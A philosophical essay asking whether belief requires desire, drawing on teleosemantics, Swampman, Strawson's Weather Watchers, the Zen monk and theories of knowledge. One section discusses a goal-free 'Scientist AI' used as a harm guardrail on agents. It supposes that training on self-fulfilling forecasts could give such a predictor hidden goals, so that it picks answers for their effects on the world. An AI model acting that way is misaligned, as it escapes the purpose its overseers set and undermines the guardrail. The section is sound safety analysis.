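Most human beliefs are too new for natural selection to have favoured them one by one. Millikan's answer is that a mechanism with a function can give functions to the things it produces. A chameleon's colouring mechanism has the function of matching the animal to its background, so when the chameleon turns brown on a brown branch, that shade has the function of hiding it there, even if no chameleon has ever been exactly that colour before. Millikan (2021) applies this to people, who inherit general capacities to form concepts from experience and then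 to form beliefs and desires with them. Papineau's example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks. Perhaps nobody had this thought before he wrote it down, but it can get its content from the system that combines concepts into thoughts, and learning may have given the concepts of a table and a toothpick their own functions. Nobody has yet shown in detail how this would work for thoughts about democracy or quarks, but rival theories haven't explained the content of such thoughts in detail either.

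### States that describe and direct at once

The frog's state both describes where the fly is and directs the tongue there. Millikan calls such states *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, on her view a state describes when its producer has the function of making it match the world, so that its consumer can perform its own function. A state directs when its consumer has the function of making the world match the state.

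The bee's dance is another example. The length and direction of one part of the dance match the nectar's position and also set the other bees' course. Nothing in the hive first registers where the nectar is and then considers whether to go. Millikan thinks the most primitive mental representations are of this kind.

An ordinary human belief only describes. Expecting rain doesn't direct a person to do anything in particular, since it may lead her to take an umbrella or to leave the hose in the shed. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives a reason for thinking that such states came later. A state that only describes is of no use until it is combined with a representation of a goal, and one that only directs needs representations of facts. An animal therefore can't use either kind unless it can combine them to work out what to do, which a frog can't. So on Millikan's account,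 beliefs and desires developed together from earlier states that were neither.

This is the closest teleosemantics comes to the claim that belief requires desire. But Millikan's argument is about what makes a purely descriptive state useful. It explains why evolution would not produce a species with beliefs and no goals, and it allows for an individual that has lost its goals. It also allows the user of a description to be outside the system that produces it. Her theory covers maps and signals between animals, such as the splash of a beaver's tail that sends other beavers diving for cover. A printed forecast could describe the weather for a householder who wants dry carpets, if the program's states have functions at all.

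Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan can't keep the two kinds of state apart, because her claim about simple states, combined with the central claims of teleosemantics, implies that every representation both describes and directs. There would then be no purely descriptive beliefs, which is hard to accept because the same expectation of rain can lead to many different actions. If Artiga's reasoning is right, it may count more against the central claims of teleosemantics than against the distinction between describing and directing, since we can draw that distinction for frogs and people without any particular theory of content.

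### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the matter there forms an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and behaves as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come only from history, none of his parts has a function and none of his states has content, so he believes nothing about the weather even when he looks at a black sky and says that it is going to pour.

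On these theories, Swampman also has no desires, since desires get their content from history too. The case therefore tests whether content depends on the past, and isn't an example of belief without desire.

Millikan and Neander accept the strange result that Swampman has no thoughts. They argue that we can imagine a Swampman with thoughts even if one is impossible, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H<sub>2</sub>O, although no such thing is possible. Neander adds that in nature only selection produces anything as intricately organised as an eye, so we habitually assume that such things have functions, and this habit misleads us about a case as unreal as Swampman. Consciousness makes their answer harder to accept. If Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson, it may *seem* to him that there is something red in front of him, and that looks like a state with content.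 Dretske is willing to deny that an exact physical duplicate must share Davidson's experiences, while Neander and Papineau deny that having an experience is enough for having content.

Papineau now prefers another reply to Swampman. He accepts the everyday judgment that Swampman would have beliefs, but says that teleosemantics is about what representation turns out to be in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. In the same way, chemists don't worry about imaginary water with a different composition. Papineau admits that teleosemantics would be false if a swampman did exist.

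It would be odd, though, if the nature of the umbrella woman's belief depended on whether lightning had ever had a freak effect in some distant swamp. Schulte argues that admitting even the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts conflicts with the aim of explaining what representation consists in. Papineau adds that complex, useful mechanisms don't in fact arise by chance, and that anyone trying to understand one has to ask what its parts are for. He compares them with watches. We could define a watch as any portable thing that keeps pace with the time of day, whatever its origin, but we would gain nothing, because people designed every actual watch to show the time. The comparison gives us a good reason to study a mechanism's history but a weaker reason to say that content consists in history, since an accidental watch with the same features would be just as useful.

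On Shea's theory, Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears but can acquire them. Landau and Keren describe how he would do so by dealing with his surroundings, learning from the results and settling into ways of acting that work. Nanay avoids the delay by defining functions differently. He says, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart and thoughts have functions from the first moment. Other philosophers have heavily criticised this account.

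### Optimised to reflect something

In 2023 Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, adopted a version of teleosemantics that has little to do with biology. On his account, a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". He wanted to explain why a map is about a territory but the territory isn't about the map. The two carry the same amount of information about each other, so information can't explain the difference. But a mapmaker changes the map to fit the territory, not the reverse, so the direction of fit comes from optimisation.

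Demski's account looks at each symbol separately, which he considers an advantage over theories on which beliefs get their content from the best overall match with the world. A blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London may have a detailed picture of the streets around him, all of it wrong. On Demski's account, we can interpret the man's beliefs without finding the part of Paris that his picture fits best. Lies are harder to explain, because a liar who says that the sun is green today hasn't chosen the words to fit the sun. Demski answers that the liar's sentence gets its meaning from the whole community's efforts to keep words matched to things by correcting misuse and discouraging lies.

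In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski (2025) responds to the Swampman case by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if some process, such as natural selection or a person's efforts, actually shaped it. It is *structurally* optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that they suit a purpose, whatever its history. We can easily explain a chess grandmaster's moves by a desire to win, and we could similarly predict a great deal about Swampman by assuming that his organs suit ordinary biological purposes and his thoughts fit the world. Swampman's thoughts are therefore as well optimised as Davidson's in the structural sense, but not optimised at all in the historical sense.

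Each sense has a consequence that is hard to accept. Gas particles move at random in such enormous numbers that some of them will probably spell "1+1=2" somewhere for an instant. If structure is enough for meaning, this accidental message means that one plus one equals two. Demski considers replying that the message wouldn't count as optimised, because we can predict the behaviour of gas far better by treating it as random than by assuming it has a purpose. He doubts that this works, since assuming a purpose lets us predict that one patch of gas very well at that moment. If history is necessary, the message in the gas means nothing, but neither do Swampman's first thoughts. Demski treats this as a choice between two useful notions and says that he could mostly accept a Swampman who has no thoughts. He also suggests that Swampman's thoughts would soon gain a history of their own, because his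 brain would start improving them as he looked around, whereas the message in the gas falls apart at once.

James Diacoumis, whose comments prompted the discussion, objects that anyone who settles for structure has given up teleosemantics. But he thinks we can distinguish the gas from Swampman without any history, because the gas has no mechanisms that produce or use the symbols, while Swampman has all of Davidson's. That seems a better way of excluding the gas than asking how well a purpose predicts it. Diacoumis admits that it leaves a problem history would have solved, because a state might have many possible users, and we would need a way to say which one fixes its content.

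Demski's condition is in one way stricter than Papineau's. Papineau's monkeys call "eagle" at clouds because false alarms do little harm, so natural selection has tuned their calls for safety at the expense of accuracy. The calls are clearly useful when there is an eagle, but it isn't obvious that something optimised them to reflect eagles accurately. Demski still expects accuracy to be common, because accurate beliefs help with almost any other goal.

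In the discussion that followed his 2023 account, Demski said that a process could in principle aim at accuracy alone and still create and maintain beliefs. He called such a process an oddity, since it is hard to see how it would have come to exist. Millikan disagrees, because she thinks a description needs a consumer with some further job to do. The unconnected weather program seems close to the process Demski described, because its training only made its forecasts more accurate. But its maker presumably wanted good forecasts for some reason, which would explain why it exists. There was then a larger goal behind the program, even if it wasn't the program's own.

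## The case for belief without goals

Demski found it hard to see how a process that aimed only at accuracy would come to exist. Some philosophers think that content needs no aim, not even at accuracy, because a state can be about rain if it depends on rain in the right way or belongs to a structure that matches the weather. If they are right, the unconnected weather program's 0.8 can be about rain whatever its maker wanted. That would still leave open whether the 0.8 is a belief, so other philosophers argue more directly that a thinker could have beliefs without wanting anything.

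### Content from information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske explained content in terms of probability, before he turned to functions. A signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age even if nobody cuts it down. The program's 0.8 doesn't carry the information that it will rain, because some days with that forecast stay dry. It may carry the information that the pressure has fallen, if only a fall in pressure could have produced that number.

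A signal of this kind can't carry false information, so Dretske used learning to explain false belief. Suppose a father teaches his daughter to recognise robins by showing her various birds and correcting her. By the end of the lessons, she goes into a certain state only when she sees a robin, and this fixes what the state is about. If a painted toy later triggers that state, she falsely believes that there is a robin in front of her.

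Fodor objected that the toy would have triggered the state during the lessons too, if anyone had shown it to her. So even then the state depended on robins or good imitations of them, and it was only luck that no imitation turned up. We could exclude the toy by saying that the lessons were about robins, but that seems to rely on what the father was trying to teach. Dretske's later theory relies on functions. Even in 1981 he didn't count every state with content as a belief, because he thought a belief must also help control what the creature does.

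Fodor's own theory, *asymmetric dependence*, does not rely on lessons. When Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, the fox sets off her state only because cats do. If cats stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if she learned to tell foxes from cats, cats would still set it off. Because of this one-way dependence, Fodor says that the state means "cat" and that the fox causes an error. The theory does not appeal to desire, evolution or even the past, so Swampman could have thoughts as soon as the lightning struck.

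Critics ask why the dependence runs in that direction. For spoken words, the obvious answer relies on people's intentions. English speakers mean to call cats "cats", and their mistakes depend on that practice. For thoughts, Fodor says the pattern of dependence is enough to give them meaning, whatever produces it. His critics suspect we can tell which way the dependence runs only because we already assume that Joan's state is *for* recognising cats.

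This criticism is not conclusive, because how we discover a dependence is separate from what the dependence is. The frog is a more useful test of Fodor's account. If frogs stopped responding to small, dark, moving things, they would stop responding to flies, but they could still snap at specks in a pond without flies. By Fodor's criterion, the frog's state is therefore about specks, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Anyone who claims the state is about food will have to add something about what the frog needs.

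Fodor's theory also covers only content. He thinks that believing something is having a mental representation that plays a certain part in the thinker's mental life. Such a representation usually interacts with desires, so his theory is compatible with the claim that nobody has beliefs without desires.

### Content from structure

A street map is about a town partly because its lines are arranged roughly like the streets. On structural accounts of content, mental states can represent in the same way. These accounts need a correspondence that Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes as assigning inner states to outer things so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. The two kinds of relation can differ. For example, cells in a rat's brain can represent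 neighbouring places by being strongly connected to each other, even if the cells are far apart.

But matching patterns are easy to find. Suppose the weather program prints 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three days. Their order matches the order of the days by chance of rain, but it also matches the order of three villages by distance from the coast and of three sisters by age. With more figures, a match has to meet more conditions, but there are also more ways to pair the figures with things. Williams says that if matching alone made something a representation, almost any structure would be one, and it would have no definite content.

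Error is a problem for the same reason. A map that puts the church on the wrong side of the river is a bad map of this town, but it may perfectly match some other arrangement of buildings. We can call it mistaken only if something besides matching makes it a map of this town.

Most defenders of structural accounts therefore add that the system must *exploit* the match. According to a summary by Lee and Calder that Williams quotes, this means that the system undertakes a task whose outcome depends on a part of the system that resembles things relevant to the task, and that success depends on how close the resemblance is. In several models of how rats plan routes, a stationary rat runs its network of place cells and uses the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The network is about the rat's surroundings because a better match with them would get the rat to the goal faster, while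 a passage in the wrong place would lead it into a wall.

This explains error well, but it does so by giving the rat a destination. The condition mentions a task, which is something one can succeed or fail at. A defender could reply that forecasting is also a task, and that the unconnected weather program succeeds at it when its figures match the weather. That seems fair, but we then need to explain why the program's task is forecasting rather than using electricity. The likely answers are its maker's purpose or its training, and both reintroduce a function, though not a desire.

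Text-based systems show why someone might still prefer a structural account of representation to a causal one. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals usually follow which and eventually answers one islander in the other's place. Bender and Koller think it can't represent coconuts because it has never encountered one. Its only link to coconuts is the islanders' messages, and people often mention coconuts when there are none nearby. But relations among the signals might match relations among things on the islands. Abdou and colleagues found a modest match like this in language models, whose internal patterns for similar colours tend to be similar.

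Williams warns against concluding from such a match that a model represents colours. The match might be a coincidence, or the model might be using some other pattern that happens to resemble the colours, such as a pattern in how people use colour words. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to find out what the match helps the model do.

### Watching the weather

The best-known example of thought cut off from action is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, whom he imagined in 1994 as living rooted to the ground all over their planet. In the description that *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes, they are intelligent and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But their bodies don't allow them to act, and they are "not even disposed to behave in any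 way".

Strawson was arguing against the view that a desire is a disposition to act. A Weather Watcher may long for sunshine and feel pleased when the clouds part. The example therefore shows at most that there can be belief and desire without action, not that there can be belief without desire.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Weather Watchers want anything. According to *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, they hold that someone desires a thing only if there is at least one action that she doesn't regard as useless for bringing it about. If we accept this and keep the rest of Strawson's description, the Weather Watchers have beliefs about the weather but no desires. So an objection meant to protect the link between desire and action also provides the example needed by those who think belief doesn't require desire. Avoiding this result requires a separate argument that the Weather Watchers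 have no beliefs either.

The objection is also doubtful in itself. People want many things that they can't affect, such as a win for their team. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, describes a man who hopes, for his friend's sake, that the friend's theory about a distant planet is right. He therefore wants the planet to be as the theory describes it. He can't affect the planet, but his desire is serious because he cares seriously about his friend.

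In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but objects that Strawson ties it too closely to pleasure. If we can imagine creatures that want things but can't act, he suggests, we can also imagine creatures that want things but can't feel pleasure. He notes that most of what we want is a means to something else, and that a man who takes cold showers for his health needn't expect to enjoy them. Roughley thinks that wanting something to happen is having an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that it happens." On his view, this attitude typically leads to action and pleasure but requires neither.

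He therefore imagines *Disaffected* Weather Watchers, who have lost all feelings of pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. On his account, they want sunshine. If he is right, removing a creature's desires takes much more than removing its ability to act, or even its feelings.

To get a being that wants nothing, we have to remove the standards as well. The creatures would then notice that it was raining and have no view about whether it should be. Roughley doesn't describe such creatures, but he thinks wanting requires the capacity to believe, because one can't set a standard for how things are to be without some idea of how things are. He adds that the converse, that believing requires the capacity to want, is "arguably not the case". Opponents of desire-based belief need that denial, but he doesn't argue for it there.

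### The monk

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk with no preferences at all. He gazes at the mountains, confident that Everest stands on the other side of the valley and that K2 does not. Offering him a bet would be pointless, because "he is indifferent among all things". They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, degrees of belief can't be defined in terms of preferences.

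One response is that nobody could be so indifferent. Surely the monk would rather not be kicked in the shins, and if he minds even that, Ramsey could use kicks as stakes to measure what he thinks about Everest. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends the link between belief and preference but doesn't recommend this response. He sees no contradiction in the description of the monk, and thinks a more general form of the problem would remain even if this monk were impossible.

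Elliott accepts that the monk refutes the view that a person's degrees of belief are nothing more than her current preferences, but he doubts that many people have ever held it. He says that many other accounts tie belief very closely to preference and still allow for the monk, and that some even imply that the monk is possible.

Elliott also gives a reason to keep preference in an account of belief. He thinks that whatever makes it true that a person has a belief of a certain strength should also explain why numbers are a good way to measure that strength. For someone with ordinary desires, preferences offer a natural explanation. Her confidence is 0.9 because the value she places on a bet lies nine tenths of the way from the losing prize to the winning one. If all we know about the monk is that he gazes at a mountain, it is hard to see what would make his confidence in Everest 0.9 and not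 0.7.

The monk's defenders could instead appeal to his evidence, and say that he has whatever degree of confidence such evidence typically produces. They could also concede that nothing makes his confidence about Everest exactly 0.9, and say only that it is greater than his confidence about tomorrow's weather. That concession seems acceptable, since few people with desires have such exact degrees of belief either.

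### What functionalists can say about him

The monk's view of Everest is related in the normal way to his eyes and, presumably, to his other beliefs, but it lacks the usual effect on his behaviour. A functionalist can reply, as Stalnaker could about the woman in the chair, that the view is still *disposed* to have this effect, since the monk would set off across the valley if he came to want to climb Everest.

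Such claims about dispositions need a limit. Without one, Milligan points out, he would already be disposed to create universes, because he would do so if he became a universe-creating god. He adopts Strawson's rule that what triggers a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent. Without this rule, a heap of the same chemicals as Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would applaud if somebody arranged it into Milligan. The rule still allows a paralysed person to have dispositions that her body prevents her from acting on, because she is already an agent.

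If an agent has to want something, giving the monk his first desire turns him into an agent, and the rule excludes the functionalist's reply. If an agent needs only the equipment for acting, the new desire is just a change in an existing agent. Milligan thinks some such changes must be allowed, because even a keen opera-goer has to notice that the opera is over before he applauds. The monk has a human brain and body that are ready to act on a desire, so it seems better to call him an agent who currently has no desire to act on. The weather program has no such equipment until somebody adds a motor and a threshold. The functionalist's reply therefore allows the monk to have beliefs without implying that the program has any.

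But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a system can have beliefs without wanting anything, and requires only that a belief be *able* to combine with a desire.

Lewis's suggestion about Karl would also let the monk keep his beliefs, because the monk is a rare exception among people who want things. It doesn't work for the Weather Watchers once we have taken away their standards, because no member of their species has ever wanted anything. A functionalist could compare them with another species whose similar states do guide action, but it isn't clear why facts about that species should settle what the Weather Watchers think. It would be more natural to ask whether their states play enough of the usual role by responding to evidence and leading to further conclusions.

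The description may also include an unstated goal. Strawson's creatures are deeply interested in the weather, and being interested in something usually involves wanting to find out about it. Even the monk directs his attention to the view rather than to his feet. Strawson's arguments about action concern publicly observable behaviour, so a creature that can't move might still act mentally, for example by doing arithmetic in its head because it wants the answer.

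This objection is strong for beliefs that take work. Finding the 500th prime number takes a long calculation, and something has to keep it going. The objection is much weaker for beliefs that take no effort. When the woman with the umbrella hears thunder, she believes that there was thunder whether or not she wanted to know. A creature with no curiosity might have many beliefs about what was in front of it and few about anything it had to investigate. It could have the harder beliefs too if something else chose its questions and kept it working on them.

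### Pretending to be an elephant

In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman argues against definitions of belief like Stalnaker's by pointing out that imagining can motivate people in the same way as believing. A child playing at being an elephant swings an arm like a trunk and dips it into a bucket to drink. He does what would make sense if he were an elephant, but he doesn't believe that he is one.

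Velleman thinks that a child absorbed in pretending to be an elephant acts directly on what he imagines. Another possible explanation is that the child knows he is a child, wants to behave like an elephant, and believes that elephants drink with their trunks, but Velleman thinks this describes an actor giving a performance. If he is right, guiding action can't be what makes a state a belief, because imagining also guides action.

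Believing, imagining and supposing all involve treating something as true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who supposes that it is raining to work out whether a match would go ahead. Velleman thinks these attitudes differ in why we treat something as true, and that in belief we do so with the aim of getting the truth right. Someone who expects rain stops expecting it when she sees the clouds clear, whereas a child imagining that his arm is a trunk can see that it isn't and carry on.

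So Velleman drops the requirement that a belief serve the believer's other desires, but adds a requirement that it aim at truth. A person can meet this requirement by intending to believe only what is true, or by having systems that form and revise her beliefs and regulate them for truth without her intending anything. In the second case the aim is a function rather than a desire. The monk can meet the requirement, provided he would change his mind about Everest if the mist lifted and showed a different mountain.

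The elephant game differs from real belief, however, because what the child imagines guides him only within limits that his beliefs set. He may pretend that a heap of sand is hay, but he won't swallow it, and if a car comes towards him he will stop pretending and run. A defender of the link between belief and action could therefore say that beliefs are the states that guide us by default, whatever we are doing. Velleman's argument shows that guiding some actions isn't *sufficient* for being a belief. It doesn't show that belief needs no connection to action, since belief might require both that connection and the aim at truth.

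### A machine meant to have no goals

Some computer scientists want to build something like the imaginary monk and Weather Watchers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". They think AI systems are most dangerous when they combine intelligence with goals and the means to pursue them. Their system would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

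The design has two parts. One is a world model that produces theories to explain the observations it receives. The other is an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system isn't supposed to settle on its favourite theory. Suppose one theory of tomorrow's weather gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, and the evidence makes the first theory three times as likely as the second. The answer should then be

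0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

This matters more when the question is about danger. If a theory with a probability of 0.1 implies that an experiment will certainly cause an explosion, the system should give an explosion a probability of at least 0.1, even if its preferred theory implies the experiment is safe.

The Scientist AI would also treat text differently from an ordinary language model, which learns what people are likely to write, including their mistakes and attempts to persuade. Bengio and his colleagues want a system that explains its observations without trying to imitate or please anyone. If it reads "this medicine is harmless" in an advertisement, it should learn that somebody wrote the sentence, perhaps to sell the medicine, and separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true. This is close to Velleman's distinction, since the system would have to regulate its answers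 by whether they were true and not by whether people would say them.

A critic will say that such a system becomes an agent as soon as its answers drive actions. Someone could ask which action is most likely to double a company's profits, have a program carry out the answer, and ask again. The resulting system would pursue profit, even though the part that answers questions hadn't changed. The weather program became part of a shutter system in the same way. Bengio and his colleagues accept that people could turn their predictor into an agent, so the design alone wouldn't prevent misuse.

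They also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and if that probability passed a threshold, the action would not go ahead. The arrangement is the same as the householder's, with harm in place of rain. They argue that people choose the threshold and what counts as harm, and that the predictor gives the same figure whatever people choose. If so, the predictor doesn't need a purpose, even though the system as a whole has one.

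That defence works only if the predictor ignores the consequences of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers read the forecast and withdraw their money. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after people had read them, it could favour a system that chose its answers for their effects, and such a system would have something like a goal. The proposed remedy is to keep the training from depending on how the answers affect the world, and to ask the system what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. This removes one source of goals but doesn't prove that no others would arise in a large network trained on a hard problem. The objection about work also applies, because a system that develops theories has to decide which ones are worth developing. If it decided by planning ahead, one could ask whether finding the answer had become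 its goal.

Suppose the design succeeded completely and the system gave rain a probability of 0.8. On Whyte's theory, this figure would have no more content than the unconnected weather program's. A functionalist who requires only that a belief be able to work with desires would need to know whether some part of the system was already able to use its figures that way, or whether its owner would have to add one. Velleman's condition seems easier to meet, provided the system corrected its answers in response to evidence. Someone who accepts the monk as a believer because his views respond to evidence and lead to further conclusions would have good reason to accept the machine too.

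In *Mental Reality*, Strawson defines a mental being as one that has experiences or is currently capable of having them, and holds that only such a being can have mental properties. He says of the underlying idea, "I am expounding an intuition, not offering an argument." On his definition, a machine without experiences may sort circles from squares as we do, but its ability isn't a mental one. So although Strawson separates thought from action, he would deny that a Scientist AI without experiences has beliefs, whether or not it had goals.

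Chalmers suggests a way to study such systems without first deciding whether they have minds. He uses the term *generalized propositional attitudes* for states that function like beliefs or desires, whether or not they are mental, and thinks even a thermostat plausibly has them. In this broad sense, researchers could say that the Scientist AI assigns rain a probability of 0.8 without settling whether that is a belief. But they would still have to show that the figure was the system's estimate and not just its output. Chalmers stresses that the same content could belong to a model of the world, a goal or a mere supposition, and the difference would matter for a machine that is supposed to have no goals.

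## Whether knowledge requires an aim

A man's barometer has been stuck at "rain" since last week. This morning he reads it and expects rain, and it happens to rain. His belief was true, and he had a reason for it, but few people would say he knew that it would rain. Since Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, philosophers have tried to say what separates knowledge from a belief that is true by luck. Some of their answers involve an aim, a function or a use. If one of those answers is correct, a system that wants nothing might represent the weather but be unable to know anything about it.

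### Hitting the target

Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target and *adroit* if the archer shot skilfully. A skilful shot can still hit by luck, as when one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot *apt* only if it hits because of the archer's skill. A belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and Sosa counts apt belief as knowledge. Someone may be very good at reading barometers, but if that skill doesn't explain why his belief is true, the belief isn't apt.

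In an interview with Marshall (2016), Sosa calls knowledge "a form of action", but he adds that its aim can be functional, so a knower need not want the truth the way an archer wants to hit a target. Our senses have the aim of representing our surroundings accurately, though nobody has to intend this, and he says the same about what he calls functional beliefs. In a *judgment*, however, a person deliberately tries to get the answer right. When the woman with the umbrella hears thunder and believes that there was thunder, her belief is functional. A forecaster who studies the charts and concludes that it will rain by noon has made a judgment.

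In *Judgment and Agency*, Sosa says that people choose to make judgments, whereas a heart doesn't choose to pump blood. He also thinks that a judgment aims at being apt as well as true, so a forecaster who was right by luck has not achieved her aim. A reviewer of the book asks what choice adds, because a mechanism's performance can also be accurate, adroit and apt. The reviewer finds nothing in the book to explain why people who judge are more than large information-processing systems. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* mentions a weaker view, on which even a judgment's aim is functional and doesn't depend on what the person is aiming at. On either view, Sosa's more basic kind of knowledge requires a function but no desire.

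Schechter argues in *Aiming at Aptness* that Sosa needs to say more about why the aims of belief are good ones, since an archer can be just as skilful when his aim is bad, such as shooting his neighbour's cat.

Alvin Plantinga's account of 1993 relies on proper function. He calls whatever turns a true belief into knowledge *warrant*, and says that a belief has it if:

- the faculties that produced the belief are working properly;
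- the believer's surroundings are enough like those for which the faculties' design plan suits them;
- the relevant part of the plan has the purpose of producing true beliefs; and
- the plan is good, so that beliefs formed this way in such surroundings are very likely to be true.

The third condition excludes some beliefs that come from healthy faculties. Suppose a seriously ill patient feels sure that she will recover, because humans have a tendency toward optimism that helps them survive illness. The tendency may be working as it should, but its purpose is survival, so even if she does recover, she didn't know that she would. Plantinga allows that unguided evolution might have supplied our design plan, although he argues that his theory makes most sense if God did.

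### Being guided by a fact

John Hyman thinks that knowing a fact is being able to be guided by it, that is, to do or think something for the reason that it is so. He does not define knowledge as a kind of belief. Hyman (2006), in *Knowledge and evidence*, compares this theory with Timothy Williamson's and argues that it explains considerably more. It gives a natural account of the stuck barometer. The man took his umbrella because he *believed* that it would rain, but we can't say that he took it because it was going to rain, since the coming rain had nothing to do with what he did.

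People keep many abilities that they never use, so on Hyman's account someone could know a fact without ever acting on it. Facts can guide thought as well as action. The monk who has no preferences may conclude that he is in the Himalayas because Everest is on the other side of the valley, and he needn't want anything to draw that conclusion. Hyman's account therefore connects knowledge to reasons, but to goals only when those reasons are reasons for action.

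Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, made goals part of his definition of knowledge. Engineers describe computers at several levels, from circuits up to programs. *The Knowledge Level* proposed another level above the program, where we ignore how a system works and consider only what it knows, what its goals are and what it can do. At this level, a system follows the principle of rationality, which means that if it knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Newell said that only agents can have knowledge, and that his agents always have goals.

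This is close to interpretationism, although Newell insisted that the knowledge level is as real as the circuits. He did not identify knowledge with anything in a machine's memory, because no finite list contains every fact an agent could use. A chess player who wants to win can use any number of facts about a position, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved. Her memory holds something from which she can work out the facts she needs. Newell summed this up by saying that representation is knowledge plus access.

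Newell's definition does not mention truth, however. If a man with a bad map walks north to reach a village that is to the south, we can predict his route by ascribing to him the "knowledge" that the village is to the north. The definition also doesn't distinguish the man with the stuck barometer from the woman who has seen the black sky, since both take umbrellas to stay dry. It seems closer to a definition of belief. It is a version of the claim that belief requires goals, and it doesn't explain why a lucky guess falls short of knowledge.

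### What a processor knows

Computer scientists who study networks often define knowledge without mentioning goals. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, adapt an idea that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation that looks the same to the processor. Write r for a complete history of the network, t for a time, and v(r, t) for the processor's view at that time, which may simply be its internal state. Then

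the processor knows p at (r, t) if and only if p is true at every (r′, t′) where v(r′, t′) = v(r, t)

Suppose a weather station sends an alarm to a processor in the householder's home whenever the air pressure is low, but the connection sometimes loses messages. There are three possible histories:

| History | Air pressure | Alarm | Home processor's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Sent and received | "Alarm" |
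| B | Low | Sent and lost | "No alarm" |
| C | Normal | Not sent | "No alarm" |

In history A, the processor knows that the pressure is low, because the pressure is low in every history where its state is "alarm". In history C, it doesn't know that the pressure is normal, because its state is the same in history B. The station can't know whether the processor has received an alarm, because the station's state is the same in A and B. If the processor sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, the station will know that the processor knows the pressure is low. But the processor won't know that the station knows this, because an acknowledgement can get lost too. We can work all this out without asking what either machine is for.

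The result depends on which histories we include. Suppose we add a history in which the pressure is normal and static on the line imitates an alarm. The processor then no longer knows in history A that the pressure is low, even though nothing in that history has changed. An engineer can decide whether to include the static by finding out how the line behaves. It is harder to decide whether, for the woman looking at the sky, we have to include a possibility in which somebody has projected black clouds onto a screen. Hendricks and Symons (2012), in *Where's the bridge*, say that defining the scenarios compatible with what someone knows is equivalent to defining knowledge. So we can use the logic to work out what follows from a choice of scenarios, but we need some other theory to make the choice. Halpern and Moses think that no definition is uniquely correct and that different ones suit different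 applications. The choice of definition then depends on the purposes of the person studying the network, but it doesn't require the processor to have a purpose of its own.

The definition also counts a great deal as knowledge. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) describes the processor's state as "ample evidence" for the facts it knows, but the processor needn't use this evidence or be aware of it. Suppose a machine stores an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it, and only one original message could have produced the encrypted one with that key. By this definition, the machine knows what the message says even if decoding it would take a billion years. A doorstop that is always in the same state knows everything that is true in every possible history, including all mathematical truths.

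Halpern and Moses recognise the problem. They say the definition of a processor's knowledge often has to take account of its computing power if that knowledge is to correspond closely to what the processor can do. Newell faced the same difficulty because his agents know everything that follows from what they know. He replied that this assumption is only an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic will be able to add a column of figures, but badly for predicting what she will conclude from new axioms in five minutes.

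*Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this approach with an older one, in which a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence stating that fact or can derive one from other sentences it stores. In the newer approach, the sentences are part of the researcher's description of the machine. Nothing inside the home processor has to be *about* air pressure, so the definition avoids the dispute over what gives a state its content. For the same reason, the definition probably doesn't capture what we mean when we say that the woman knows it is going to rain.

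### Reliable processes

Reliabilists define knowledge in terms of belief. Alvin Goldman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. Roughly, someone knows something if she has a true belief about it that comes from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. Looking at the sky may be a reliable way to judge the weather, while looking at a stuck barometer isn't. A process can be reliable in this sense even if nobody wants it to be.

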